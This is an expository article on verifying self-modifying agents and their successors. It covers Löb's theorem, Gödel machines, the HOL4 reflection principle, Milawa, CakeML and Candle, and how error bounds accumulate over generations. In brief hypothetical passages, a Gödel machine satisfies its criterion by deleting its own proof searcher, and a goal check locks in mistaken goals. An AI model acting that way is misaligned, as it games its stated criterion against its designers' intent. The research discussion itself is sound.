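In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Those agents can approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward way to formalise this fails, and in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use a small model to show why.

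In one design, an agent has a default action and a "suggester", a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester may propose a different action, along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The proof must use the axioms and rules of a fixed theory T. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes that the theorems of T are true can see that this agent does at least as well as its default.

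Suppose the agent now considers a successor of the same design, which also uses T. It would like to repeat that argument:

1. The successor takes either its default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good. The agent can establish this by inspecting the successor's code.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the successor's action is at least as good as its default.

The agent's own proofs are also in T, and T cannot prove step 2 unless it is inconsistent. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ mean "T proves φ", and let T include ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

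- Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Let T* be T with the extra axiom "not φ".
- In T*, φ is false, so □φ must be false too. T* therefore proves that T does not prove φ.
- If T does not prove φ, then adding "not φ" to T causes no contradiction. T* can prove this as well, so it proves its own consistency.
- By Gödel's theorem, T* is inconsistent. "Not φ" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

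So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it already proves. Taking φ to be "0 = 1" shows that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. The Löbian obstacle is this limit applied to the successor. If T proved step 2 for every possible action, it would also prove that no available action is worse than the default.

If the agent had the successor's action and proof, it could recheck the proof and would not need step 2. It needs that general statement only because it can't predict the action. Limited memory does not remove the obstacle by itself, because a version of Löb's theorem also applies to reasoners that consider only proofs of limited length.

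Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have the same problem and a further one. A Gödel machine must prove that switching is better than staying as it is. But if its axioms were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove anything, and might happen to find a proof that leads it to the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any switch is strictly better.

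This suggests that a Gödel machine may make very few switches, without contradicting Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which describes the switches it does make. It also weakens the argument that humans could do no better without a proof, because a human who believes that T's theorems are true would approve the successor in the model. Fallenstein and Soares worked with a simplified version of the Gödel machine, so the extent of the problem for Schmidhuber's design is less certain.

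### Ways round the obstacle

A theory can include its own trustworthiness as an axiom, but Gödel's theorem makes that theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares describe how such trust could go wrong in practice. An agent's goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its identical successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it waits. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox.

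An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't complete that argument, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake in this case, and a good way around the obstacle must also avoid that mistake. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, an early proposal called Marcello's Waterfall failed because it allowed the mistake again.

The simplest alternative is to let each successor use a weaker theory. T₀ is ZFC, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven replacements the agent uses T₀, and the argument can't justify another replacement.

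Fallenstein had earlier constructed an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is trustworthy, but only for statements of the form "for every k, ψ(k)", where a program can decide whether ψ(k) is true for any given k. For example, ψ(k) could be "the agent has not destroyed the world by time k". With this sequence, the agent can be replaced any number of times, but its criterion has to have this form.

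Fallenstein and Soares show how to make it fit. Each step gives a utility between 0 and 1, which counts with some weight, and the weights add up to a finite total. Let A(k) be the weighted utility of the new action over the first k steps, B(m) that of the default over the first m steps, and R(k) the total weight of all steps after the first k. The new action is at least as good as the default exactly when

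A(k) + R(k) ≥ B(m) for all k and m.

The left side is an upper bound on the new action's total, because it uses the highest possible utility for every later step. The right side is a lower bound on the default's total. Suppose the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the default earns ½ at every step. An action that earns nothing in the first two steps and 1 in every later step fails the test at k = m = 2, because 0 + ¼ is less than ⅜.

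Fallenstein and Soares require all these quantities to be rational and computable so that a program can decide each comparison. No program can decide every comparison between arbitrary computable real numbers, and exact real arithmetic has the same limit. Finite machine numbers qualify because they are rational, but rounding their sums can make the comparison an unstable test.

Both methods assume that the agent acts on formal proofs, which MIRI thinks real systems are unlikely to do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility instead.

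### A reflection principle in HOL4

Model polymorphism avoids the procrastination paradox without limiting the number of replacements. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented it in HOL4, a proof assistant related to HOL Light, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015).

They began with a formal copy of HOL4's logic inside HOL4 itself, called inner HOL. For a given statement φ, their software proves the reflection principle that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true. The software is about 1,800 lines of code, supported by 1,000 lines of proof script. It uses an earlier soundness theorem, which shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every interpretation that satisfies the axioms. It then builds a model in which φ means the same thing as it does outside inner HOL.

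HOL cannot prove that such a model exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size larger than the set of all subsets of any smaller set, and larger than the union of any smaller collection of smaller sets. Set theorists often study this assumption, but ZFC cannot prove it unless ZFC is inconsistent.

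The outer proof uses the assumption, and the inner proof can't use the same one again. Reflecting on a proof that assumes one such cardinal takes two, and reflecting on that takes three. To cover a whole line of successors, Fallenstein and Kumar define two statements:

- LCA(t): there are t of these cardinals, each larger than the one before.
- Safe(t, v): version v of the system, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates.

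A running version may install v only if it has a proof that, for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v). The reflection principle turns such a proof into the slightly weaker conclusion that, for every t, LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).

That is enough to verify the initial version. Suppose LCA(t + 1) holds and someone has checked directly that the initial version behaves safely until its first update. Whatever it installs is then safe for t further updates, so the initial version is safe for t + 1. The proof needs the extra cardinal to cover the extra update. Because the result has the same form as the proof that each update needs, later versions can use the same argument to approve their own successors.

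The remaining assumption is that LCA(t) is true for every t. This follows from the existence of a still larger kind of infinite set, called a Mahlo cardinal. Assuming it takes no computing time, and nobody has found a contradiction in it. Anyone who relies on ZFC already trusts axioms they can't prove consistent, but these assumptions are stronger, and the safety of every later version depends on them. The theorem prover Milawa avoids them by accepting a new proof checker only if every theorem provable with the new one was already provable with the old one.

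### Logic, implementation and specification

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate their method with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. They point out that verifying it requires both a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs and a guarantee that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. The argument for trusting a successor also depends on protecting the file being the right goal, which neither of these establishes.

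| Gap | Question | What can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Is everything that the successor can prove true? | A reflection principle, at the price of a stronger assumption |
| Implementation | Does the successor's code behave like the abstract reasoner in the theorem? | A refinement proof, with all its side conditions |
| Specification | Is the criterion the right one? | The judgement of the people who set it |

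Closing the logical gap does not help if the code differs from the reasoner. Suppose the agent has proved that a successor is safe if it always chooses the action with the highest total reward. The successor's code keeps the running total in single precision and adds one point at a time. When the total reaches 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, adding one no longer changes it, as happened to the bfloat16 total at 256. From then on, the code computes the same total for an action that earns a point as for one that earns nothing, so it ranks them equally. At one point per second, this happens after 194 days. The theorem is still true of the abstract reasoner, but it does not apply to the program the machine is running.

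Suppose a refinement proof and a verified compiler guarantee that the code does exactly what the abstract reasoner does. If the reasoner's theory is inconsistent, the reasoner can prove that any action is safe, and the code will carry out that action correctly. The refinement proof doesn't rule this out, because it only shows that the code matches the reasoner.

Even a successor with a sound logic and correct code can satisfy the wrong criterion. A new version of the operating system might meet the requirement never to overwrite the file, yet delete it. The published standard for aircraft positions had this kind of fault, since it failed even in exact arithmetic.

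A Gödel machine can change its utility function only after proving that the change is better according to the current one. As Schmidhuber says, this protects the machine against bogus goals, but it equally protects a mistaken goal it already has. He also mentions environments in which the machine maximises its reward by repeating one simple action forever. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. That would satisfy the criterion, though its designers probably didn't intend it.

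### The agent's own proof checker

The implementation gap also affects the proving agent, because its proof about the successor is the output of a finite program. Schmidhuber's machine builds proofs with six instructions, designed so that none of them can add an incorrect theorem. One of them applies a rule of logic to the mth and nth theorems in the current proof. But this is an abstract description, and the code that carries out the instructions must refine it. If the code stored m in a 32-bit word that wraps around, a request for theorem 2³² + 5 would fetch theorem 5, and the conclusion might not follow. The reference-counting bug in Lean was a real error of this type.

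Löb's theorem does not prevent an agent from proving that its checker's code follows the rules of T, because that statement is about code and rules and doesn't require T's theorems to be true. But the agent would use the same checker to check the proof, and a faulty checker might accept a false proof of its own correctness. Evidence that the first checker is correct therefore has to come from outside it, for example from a second checker with its own code, compiler and chip.

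Fallenstein and Kumar note that if every version keeps the same replacement mechanism, its checker and logic need verifying only once. If successors may change the checker, each change needs a new refinement proof. Changing the hardware has a similar effect. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a lifetime of 100 years that takes ten years to build a faster computer. The old hardware axioms would not describe the new computer, so the machine would need new axioms, including the correct limits on the new computer's numbers, before it could prove anything about a program running on it.

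## Has a program ever replaced itself with a version proved correct down to machine code?

The closest case is Milawa, a theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker ten times. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) starts from a checker simple enough for people to verify by reading it. A later proof connected the whole prover to the machine code that runs it. Davis designed the ten replacements in advance, so Milawa is not an agent that invents its successors, but it does approve them by checking a proof about each new checker before installing it.

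### The first switch

Milawa's original checker, Level 1, accepts a proof only if every step follows one of the basic rules of its logic. Two of those rules are:

- Propositional schema: for any formula A, "not A, or A" is a theorem.
- Cut: from "A or B" and "not A, or C", conclude "B or C".

Suppose a proof has reached "A or B" and needs "B or A". Level 1 has no rule for swapping the two halves, so the proof must state "not A, or A" and then apply cut to the two statements to get "B or A". Level 2 accepts the swap as a single step. It has 26 shortcuts of this kind, one of which saves eight Level 1 steps.

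Before Level 2 can take over, Level 1 must accept a proof of what Davis calls the fidelity claim. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, state it roughly as follows:

For every x, if Level 2 accepts x as a proof, then Level 1 accepts some p as a proof of the same formula.

The switch then takes five steps.

1. The user defines Level 2 as a function in Milawa's logic. The kernel, a small program that contains Level 1 and processes commands, adds the definition to its axioms and also compiles it as a Lisp program.
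2. For each shortcut, the user defines a function that writes the step out in full, and proves that Level 1 accepts the result and that it ends in the right formula.
3. By induction, anyone could expand a whole Level 2 proof in this way, which establishes the fidelity claim.
4. Level 1 checks the argument. It contains 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems, and the proofs fill 1.7 gigabytes.
5. On the command "switch", the kernel looks for the fidelity claim among the theorems it has accepted. If the claim is there, the kernel uses Level 2 to check every later proof.

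The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the kernel runs a program. Milawa closes this implementation gap by using one definition for both. The exceptions are functions that pick an object with a given property even when no algorithm can find one. The fidelity claim needs such a function to express "some p". Its Lisp version stops with an error when called, so the kernel can never get a wrong answer from it.

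### Eleven levels

Level 11 is a full theorem prover, and one of its proof steps can combine rewriting, case splitting and other methods. Switching directly from Level 1 to Level 11 would require a Level 1 proof too large to construct. Davis and Myreen illustrate this with one lemma about Milawa's expression evaluator. They measured the size of its proof at each level in conses, the two-part cells from which Lisp builds its data.

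| Level | New kinds of step | Proof size (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules only | Failed with over 25 GB allocated | – |
| 2 | Propositional shortcuts | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for later levels | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Reasoning from recorded assumptions | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Core of case splitting | 426 | 2,737 |
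| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Recorded rewriting steps | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Conditional rewriting | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

Davis used the full prover to find the fidelity proofs but did not trust it to check them, so each proof was translated into a form that the level below could check. Proofs of a prover's fidelity would convince nobody if only that prover had checked them, which Davis compares to asking people whether they ever lie.

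All ten fidelity claims compare the new checker with Level 1, not with the checker it replaces, so the standard of proof is the same at Level 11 as at Level 2.

### Why Löb's theorem does not prevent this

Let □₁φ mean that Level 1 can prove φ, and □₂φ that Level 2 can. The fidelity claim is □₂φ → □₁φ. The Löbian obstacle concerns a different statement, □₁φ → φ, which means that everything Level 1 proves is true. Milawa never has to prove that statement. Each new checker only provides a faster way to prove formulas that Level 1 could already prove. A Level 1 proof of each formula has to exist, but nobody has to construct it, and it may be too big for any real computer. Moore, in *Milawa*, therefore describes the guarantee as holding "resource constraints aside".

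Milawa therefore cannot approve a checker with stronger axioms, even if people have good reason to believe them, because that checker would accept formulas Level 1 can't prove. The agents that Fallenstein and Soares studied also need more than a fidelity claim, because they want their successors' actions to be good, not merely to have a proof that the actions are good.

Milawa depends at one point on a proved statement being true. Level 1 proves the fidelity claim that a Level 1 proof exists for everything Level 2 accepts, and the kernel then relies on that claim. Davis and Myreen justify this from outside Milawa, in HOL4, which has a stronger logic. They prove there that every theorem of Milawa's logic is true, including the fidelity claims.

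### From the logic to the x86 code

The HOL4 proof has three parts:

- Logic: Milawa's rules prove only true formulas.
- Kernel: its 1,700 lines of Lisp accept only what the rules can prove, even after a switch.
- Runtime: Jitawa, a Lisp system built for Milawa, executes Lisp programs correctly. It consists of 8,200 lines of x86 machine code and includes a compiler, so a newly installed checker also runs as correctly compiled machine code.

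Together they give one theorem. If Jitawa starts with enough memory and receives the kernel's source code followed by any input, it eventually stops. Either it stops with an error message, or every formula it has printed as a theorem is true. The input can include any sequence of switches, so the theorem also covers a Level 12, although nobody has written one.

The error clause covers the limits of a finite machine. Milawa's logic has unbounded natural numbers, but Jitawa represents only those below 2³⁰ and stops with an error if a sum reaches that limit. If the sum wrapped around to 0 instead, the kernel could accept "(2³⁰ − 1) + 1 = 0" as a theorem, because one of Milawa's rules evaluates arithmetic by running it. Jitawa may also stop if it runs out of room for data, the stack, symbols or compiled code, or if a symbol is longer than 254 characters. It can hold at most 2³¹ conses, which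 take up 16 gigabytes.

The theorem would also hold for a program that always stopped immediately with an error, so Davis and Myreen ran Milawa through all ten switches on Jitawa. The run took five days, about eight times as long as on a fast unverified Lisp system, and finished without an error.

The project took about four person-years. The proof exposed two minor bugs in the kernel, one of which let it accept malformed definitions as axioms. Davis and Myreen saw no way to derive a false statement from either bug, but many careful people had read the code without noticing them. The theorem relies on HOL4, on the accuracy of the x86 model, and on the operating system for input and output.

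### A compiler that compiles itself

CakeML, the verified compiler that Becker and colleagues extended with floating-point optimisations, has also produced a verified copy of itself. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, in *CakeML*, were the first to bootstrap a verified compiler, which means compiling the compiler with itself. They did this inside HOL4:

1. They defined the compiler as a mathematical function, compile, and proved that for every source program its output behaves as the source program should.
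2. A tool translated the definition of compile into CakeML source code and proved that this code computes the same function.
3. HOL4 evaluated compile on that source code by logical inference. The result was a theorem that the output is one particular string of bytes.
4. By the theorem from step 1, those bytes behave like the source code, so they too compute compile.

Running an ordinary executable in step 3 might have produced the same bytes, but there would be no theorem about them. The approach relies on the transitivity of refinement, and the program being refined is the compiler itself.

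The finished binary runs without HOL4. If it compiles its own source code without running out of memory, the result is also a correct compiler, and so is the result of compiling that source again with the new binary. If a programmer changes the source, the theorem still guarantees a faithful translation, but someone has to prove that the changed source describes a correct compiler.

### What "out of memory" permits

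CakeML's integers have arbitrary precision, so they have no fixed limit like Jitawa's 2³⁰. The code that it generates includes a verified library for large integers and a verified garbage collector, which reclaims memory that the program can no longer reach, as Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend*. The remaining side condition is about memory. Every behaviour of the machine code must be one of two things:

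- a behaviour that the source program allows; or
- the beginning of such a behaviour, followed by an exit with an out-of-memory error.

The compiler's theorem allows the compiled program to stop early. Stopping early adds no wrong output, so guarantees that something bad never happens are preserved, but guarantees that something good eventually happens are not. For example, if a source program provably prints "y" forever, the compiled program may print it three times and stop.

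Stopping early is harmless in a proof checker, since it only leaves some theorems unproved, but when software on a rocket stops early it can cause an accident, as it did on Ariane 501.

In 2020, CakeML's developers added a way to remove the exception for individual programs. They defined a space cost for programs in one of the compiler's intermediate languages, which adds up the data the program can still reach and the stack it is using. If a user proves that these never exceed the available heap and stack, the machine code has only behaviours the source program allows. The program that prints "y" forever then does so on the modelled machine. The space cost leaves out data the garbage collector can reclaim, so even a program that never ends can have a finite bound.

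Each program needs its own proof that it will not run out of memory. A compiler or proof checker cannot have a single memory bound for all inputs, because the input alone may be larger than the memory. To guarantee that its successor would keep running, an agent would have to limit the successor's inputs or show that the successor handles large ones in pieces.

### Candle

Candle, which CakeML compiles to machine code, is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Its developers proved in HOL4 that it accepts only true theorems. Because HOL4's logic is essentially the same as HOL Light's, the proof needs an extra assumption, that there is a universe of sets large enough to interpret the logic. The reflection principle of Fallenstein and Kumar also needed an extra assumption. Milawa's proof did not, because Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL4's.

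HOL Light's small-kernel design is known as LCF style. Users write their own proof methods as ordinary programs, which can produce a theorem only by calling the kernel. Users can write these programs while the prover is running, so a verified version of the prover must be able to compile and run new code safely. Sewell, Myreen and colleagues extended CakeML to allow this in *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (2023). They know of no earlier verified run-time environment that could support a standard LCF-style prover.

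Candle also has CakeML's memory condition. It may stop in the middle of a proof, but the theorems it has already accepted are still true.

The Milawa prover verifies a new proof method once and then uses it without writing out the basic steps. In the Candle prover, a new method needs no proof, but the kernel has to carry out every basic step each time someone uses it.

### An unfinished agent

Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, tried to use these tools for an agent that modifies itself. The agent was meant to operate in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build, inspect, program and destroy other robots. It used the suggester design that Fallenstein and Soares analysed, and its task was to turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot is never destroyed.

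By 2017 the researchers had formalised Botworld, designed the agent and proved part of its correctness. Two problems slowed them down. A running CakeML program could not yet execute new code, so they had to splice the suggester's code into the agent's program. Sewell and colleagues later removed that limitation. The suggester's proofs also had to contain a copy of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism, and the reflection software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions.

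Kumar and Fallenstein estimated that finishing the agent would take another four person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. They made that estimate long before AI agents wrote proof libraries such as VSCL, so it is a poor guide to the work needed today.

### Exact answers and fixed specifications

Milawa, the CakeML compiler and Candle all work on symbols and whole numbers. Their machine code either represents a value exactly or stops, so no rounding error can pass from one version to the next. A checker's verdict is also either right or wrong, with no error tolerance.

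None of these systems changes its specification either. Milawa compares every checker with Level 1, CakeML's theorem refers to one fixed definition of the language, and Candle's kernel always implements the same logic. People wrote these specifications and chose which new versions to verify.

A numerical successor would need a fidelity claim with a tolerance, such as "the new controller's output is always within ε of the old one's". If agreement were exact, it would make no difference whether Milawa compared Level 11 with Level 10 or with Level 1, because exact agreement is transitive. Agreement within ε is not transitive, so every controller in a series could be within ε of its predecessor while the last differed from the first by more than ε.

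## How do errors and range conditions add up over generations of successors?

Call the original program P₀ and its successors P₁, P₂ and so on. Suppose that for each k, someone proves that the outputs of Pₖ and Pₖ₋₁ differ by at most εₖ for every input in a set D. A short derivation from these proofs then gives a bound on how much the outputs of Pₙ and P₀ can differ.

### Adding up the drift

For any x in D, the triangle inequality gives

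|Pₙ(x) − P₀(x)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

With a tolerance of 0.001 per generation, the drift after 1,000 generations is at most 1. Independent errors of random sign would largely cancel and typically leave a drift of about 0.03. The provable bound is still 1, though, because the successors may all err in the same direction, for instance if each one saves time by cutting off digits instead of rounding.

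Whether the drift matters depends on the safety margin. Suppose P₀ outputs positions for a drone, and these are always at least 5 metres inside the area where it may fly. A successor is still safe if its total drift is at most 5 metres. In general, a margin m survives n generations if

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ ≤ m.

At one centimetre per generation, the guarantee lasts for 500 generations. The drone may well stay inside the area after that, but the proofs no longer show that it will. If the 5-metre margin refers to an ideal calculation over the reals, the error of P₀ must also be subtracted from it.

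Programs that control something over time need a tolerance for timing too. Two thermostats may switch off a tenth of a second apart, and in between, one is on while the other is off. *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata* (Mohaqeqi and Mousavi, 2016) builds on an earlier definition that allows for this. Two signals are (τ, ε)-close if every point on either one has a counterpart on the other at most τ away in time and ε away in value. This relation is "semi-transitive", meaning that if A is (τ₁, ε₁)-close to B, and B is (τ₂, ε₂)-close to C, then A is (τ₁ + τ₂, ε₁ + ε₂)-close to C. Over a series of controllers, the timing and value tolerances therefore add up separately.

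### When a successor inherits data

The sum covers programs that receive the same input. A successor may also inherit data that its predecessor computed, such as a table for correcting sensor readings, and then update it. If the update magnifies distances by a factor of up to L and adds a new error of up to ε, the total error Eₙ satisfies Eₙ ≤ L × Eₙ₋₁ + ε. Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives

Eₙ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

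when L is not 1, and nε when it is. The table uses ε = 10⁻⁶.

| L | 10 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 1.1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 | 2.5 × 10³⁶ |

If each generation magnifies the error it inherits by 10 percent (L = 1.1), the magnification has little effect after ten generations. After a hundred, however, new errors of a millionth per generation give a bound of 0.14 on the total error. If L is below 1, the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however many generations follow. This happens, for example, when each successor recalibrates its sensors against an outside standard and so removes part of the error it inherited.

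A single value of L can be too crude. The error functions of Westbrook and Chaudhuri let the magnification depend on the input, so a chain that avoids sensitive inputs gets a better bound. Using a worst-case L can also hide cancellation between errors, as it did in the naive analysis of the vibrating string.

### Dividing a fixed budget

An agent that may replace itself any number of times needs tolerances whose infinite sum stays within the margin. If the first tolerance is small enough, halving the tolerance for each successor works, and so does making the kth tolerance proportional to 1/k². Equal tolerances eventually add up to more than any margin, and so do tolerances proportional to 1/k, since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes two schedules that shrink roughly like 1/k² for dividing a total probability of error,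 and the same arithmetic applies to distances.

Take a total budget of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, and programs that return double-precision numbers between 1 and 2.

| Tolerance for generation k | Tolerance for generation 10 | Generations until it falls to 2⁻⁵³ |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ / 2ᵏ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 33 |
| 2⁻²⁰ × 6/(π²k²) | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ | about 72,000 |
| 2⁻²⁰ / (k(k + 1)) | 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ | about 93,000 |
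| 2⁻²⁰ / N, for N generations in all | depends on N | reached from the start if N is 2³³, about 8.6 billion |

A tolerance equal to the unit roundoff, 2⁻⁵³, is a practical end point. Machine numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻⁵² apart, so two outputs in that range that differ by no more than 2⁻⁵³ must be identical. Once the tolerance is that small, the agent can still install a faster successor, but only one that reproduces its predecessor's outputs bit for bit. No schedule can give more than 2³³ generations a tolerance of at least 2⁻⁵³, because the tolerances would add up to more than the budget. Dividing the budget equally comes closest to that limit, but requires knowing the number of generations in advance.

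The error budget also has to cover the proven error bounds, which may be far larger than the actual errors. If every bound were as loose as the one in the proof about the vibrating string, the bounds for a chain of successors would add up to more than the budget long before the programs had drifted noticeably.

### Comparing each successor with the original

No error budget is needed across generations if every proof refers to the original specification instead of the predecessor. If each successor meets the same specification with tolerance ε, the millionth is within ε of the ideal f(x), just like the first. Any two generations differ by at most 2ε, because each is within ε of the same value.

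The disadvantage is that a proof against the original specification has to cover the whole program, including parts that have not changed for many generations, whereas a proof that one small change alters the output by at most 10⁻¹² may be short. An agent could combine the two methods by comparing 99 successors in a row with their predecessors, at a tolerance of δ each, and proving the hundredth directly against the specification. The distance from the ideal would then never exceed ε + 99δ, because each direct proof returns the bound to ε.

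Regulators of medical software face the same choice when a manufacturer keeps updating an approved product. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, study "bio-creep", a gradual decline in quality through updates that each look acceptable. They measured quality by sensitivity, the share of sick people whom a test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears. In one simulation, each new model lost a little on one measure and gained half as much on the other. If the loss alternates between the measures, both are lower after two updates. Quality consistently declined under a policy that compared each model only with the latest approved one. Policies that required every new model to be acceptable relative to all earlier approved models kept the decline under control. Comparing with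 all of them, rather than only the original, also protects improvements made since the original.

Exact refinement accumulates no error, but it can be too strict. A deterministic program gives one output for each input, so a successor that refines it must give the same output on every input where the predecessor is guaranteed to finish. If the predecessor returns 1.4142 for √2, a successor that returns 1.41421356 does not refine it, even though the new answer is more accurate. The successor does refine a specification that accepts anything within 0.0001 of √2. An agent that wants to improve its accuracy therefore has to keep the original specification, not just the latest program.

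### Ranges that a successor outgrows

The sum of the tolerances bounds the total error only for inputs that every proof in the chain covers. If the proof about P₁ covers inputs from −100 to 100 and the proof about P₂ covers −50 to 200, the combined bound holds from −50 to 100. Each new proof either narrows this range or leaves it unchanged.

In an ordinary refinement, a successor must accept every input its predecessor accepted. It may accept more, and refinement puts no limit on what it does with the extra inputs. Suppose P₁ handles velocities up to 32,767 and P₂ accepts any velocity. P₂ can return nonsense for 40,000 and still refine P₁. If the agent then requires P₃ to refine P₂ exactly, P₃ has to return the same nonsense. Someone therefore has to specify what a successor should do with the extra inputs before it starts accepting them.

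Approximations are also valid only within a range. If a successor still replaces sin x with x but works with larger angles, the old tolerance no longer applies.

Running time may be the easiest range condition for a successor to break. Mohaqeqi and Mousavi's relation compares two systems only up to a time T and a maximum number of jumps, which are sudden changes such as a thermostat switching off. Two controllers that are close after an hour can be far apart after a day, just as the Patriot's clock was accurate enough for only the first few hours. A successor that runs longer than its predecessors needs new proofs, even if its code is the same.

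Chaining the proofs also shortens the time that the combined result covers. Suppose each proof covers times up to T and allows a timing difference of τ, and ignore the limit on jumps. A moment in P₀'s signal may correspond to one that is τ later in P₁'s, which may correspond to one another τ later in P₂'s. Each of these moments must fall before T for the next proof to apply, so the combined result for n generations is certain only up to T − (n − 1)τ. With a timing tolerance of 0.01 seconds and 1,000 generations, about the last ten seconds are lost.

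Planning further ahead has a similar effect when the system involves chance. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) compares a simplified model with the full system using two numbers: a tolerance ε on the outputs, and a probability δ that the two fail to stay matched at any one step. Over N steps, the system's chance of staying inside a safe region is at least

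(the model's chance of staying in the region shrunk by ε) − (1 − (1 − δ)^(N+1)).

Shrinking the region by ε serves as the safety margin. The subtracted term grows with the number of steps the agent plans ahead. For δ = 10⁻⁴, it is about 1 percent over 100 steps and about 63 percent over 10,000. A successor that plans a hundred times further ahead can therefore have a much weaker guarantee than its predecessor, even with the same ε and δ.

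### Small chances of failure

Error tolerances and failure probabilities need separate budgets, because a tolerance limits the size of an error, while a small probability of failure still allows an error of any size. If a proof is wrong or a chip malfunctions while checking it, the successor may do anything, and no safety margin is certain to be large enough.

Suppose each replacement has a one-in-a-million chance of going catastrophically wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a million generations is

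1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63 percent.

To keep the total at 1 percent, the chance per generation has to be about 10⁻⁸.

The total risk depends on whether failures are independent. If the only risk is a bug in a checker that all generations share, and the chance that the bug exists is one in a million, the total risk is at most one in a million, however often the agent uses the checker. Random hardware faults are closer to independent, because every new computation is exposed to them. If nothing is known about how the failures are related, the safe assumption is that their probabilities add up.

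A good record is weak evidence against rare failures. If each replacement had a 50 percent chance of failing, ten in a row would all be safe only once in 1,024 times. But if the chance were one in a million, all ten would almost always be safe.

The total also stays small if the risk falls quickly enough from one generation to the next. Risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to less than 0.012, even over infinitely many generations. Wu and colleagues use this fact to build a self-improving system. Their system tests each candidate against the current version on new data, whereas a Gödel machine must prove that the candidate is better. The kth test may accept a candidate that is no better with probability at most αₖ, and the αₖ add up to at most δ, so the chance of ever accepting such a candidate is also at most δ.

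Stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, δ is 5 percent and αₖ is δ/(k(k + 1)). To have at least a 90 percent chance of accepting a candidate whose average score is 0.01 higher, a formula from Wu and colleagues gives these sufficient numbers of comparisons:

- about 236,000 for the first test
- about 631,000 for the thousandth
- about 995,000 for the millionth

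A fixed limit on the data per test slows progress. In one of their models, with at most 512 comparisons, the chance of accepting a certain useful change was 28.7 percent at the 5 percent level, but 4.6 percent at the level for the tenth test. They also prove that if the evidence from one test can favour a candidate only up to a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, so the agent would eventually stop improving.

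Their experiments support testing on new data more than they support the shrinking levels. In one, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method. When it relied on a quick check with eight samples, 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs accepted at least one change that was no improvement. This never happened with the full method, which needed about nine times as many comparisons, but it also never happened with a constant 5 percent level, which needed fewer comparisons than the full method. In artificial examples, the shrinking levels reduced mistakes from between 3 and 4 percent of runs to 0.2 percent or less, but nearly all the mistakes they prevented were cases of accepting changes that made no difference.

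### The case for near-certain proof

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argue in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an AI improving itself may have to make a million successive changes to its code without a single catastrophe. They say that an agent whose tactic fails can update its model of the world and try again, but a change that damages its goals may be permanent, because the changed agent has no reason to want its old goals back.

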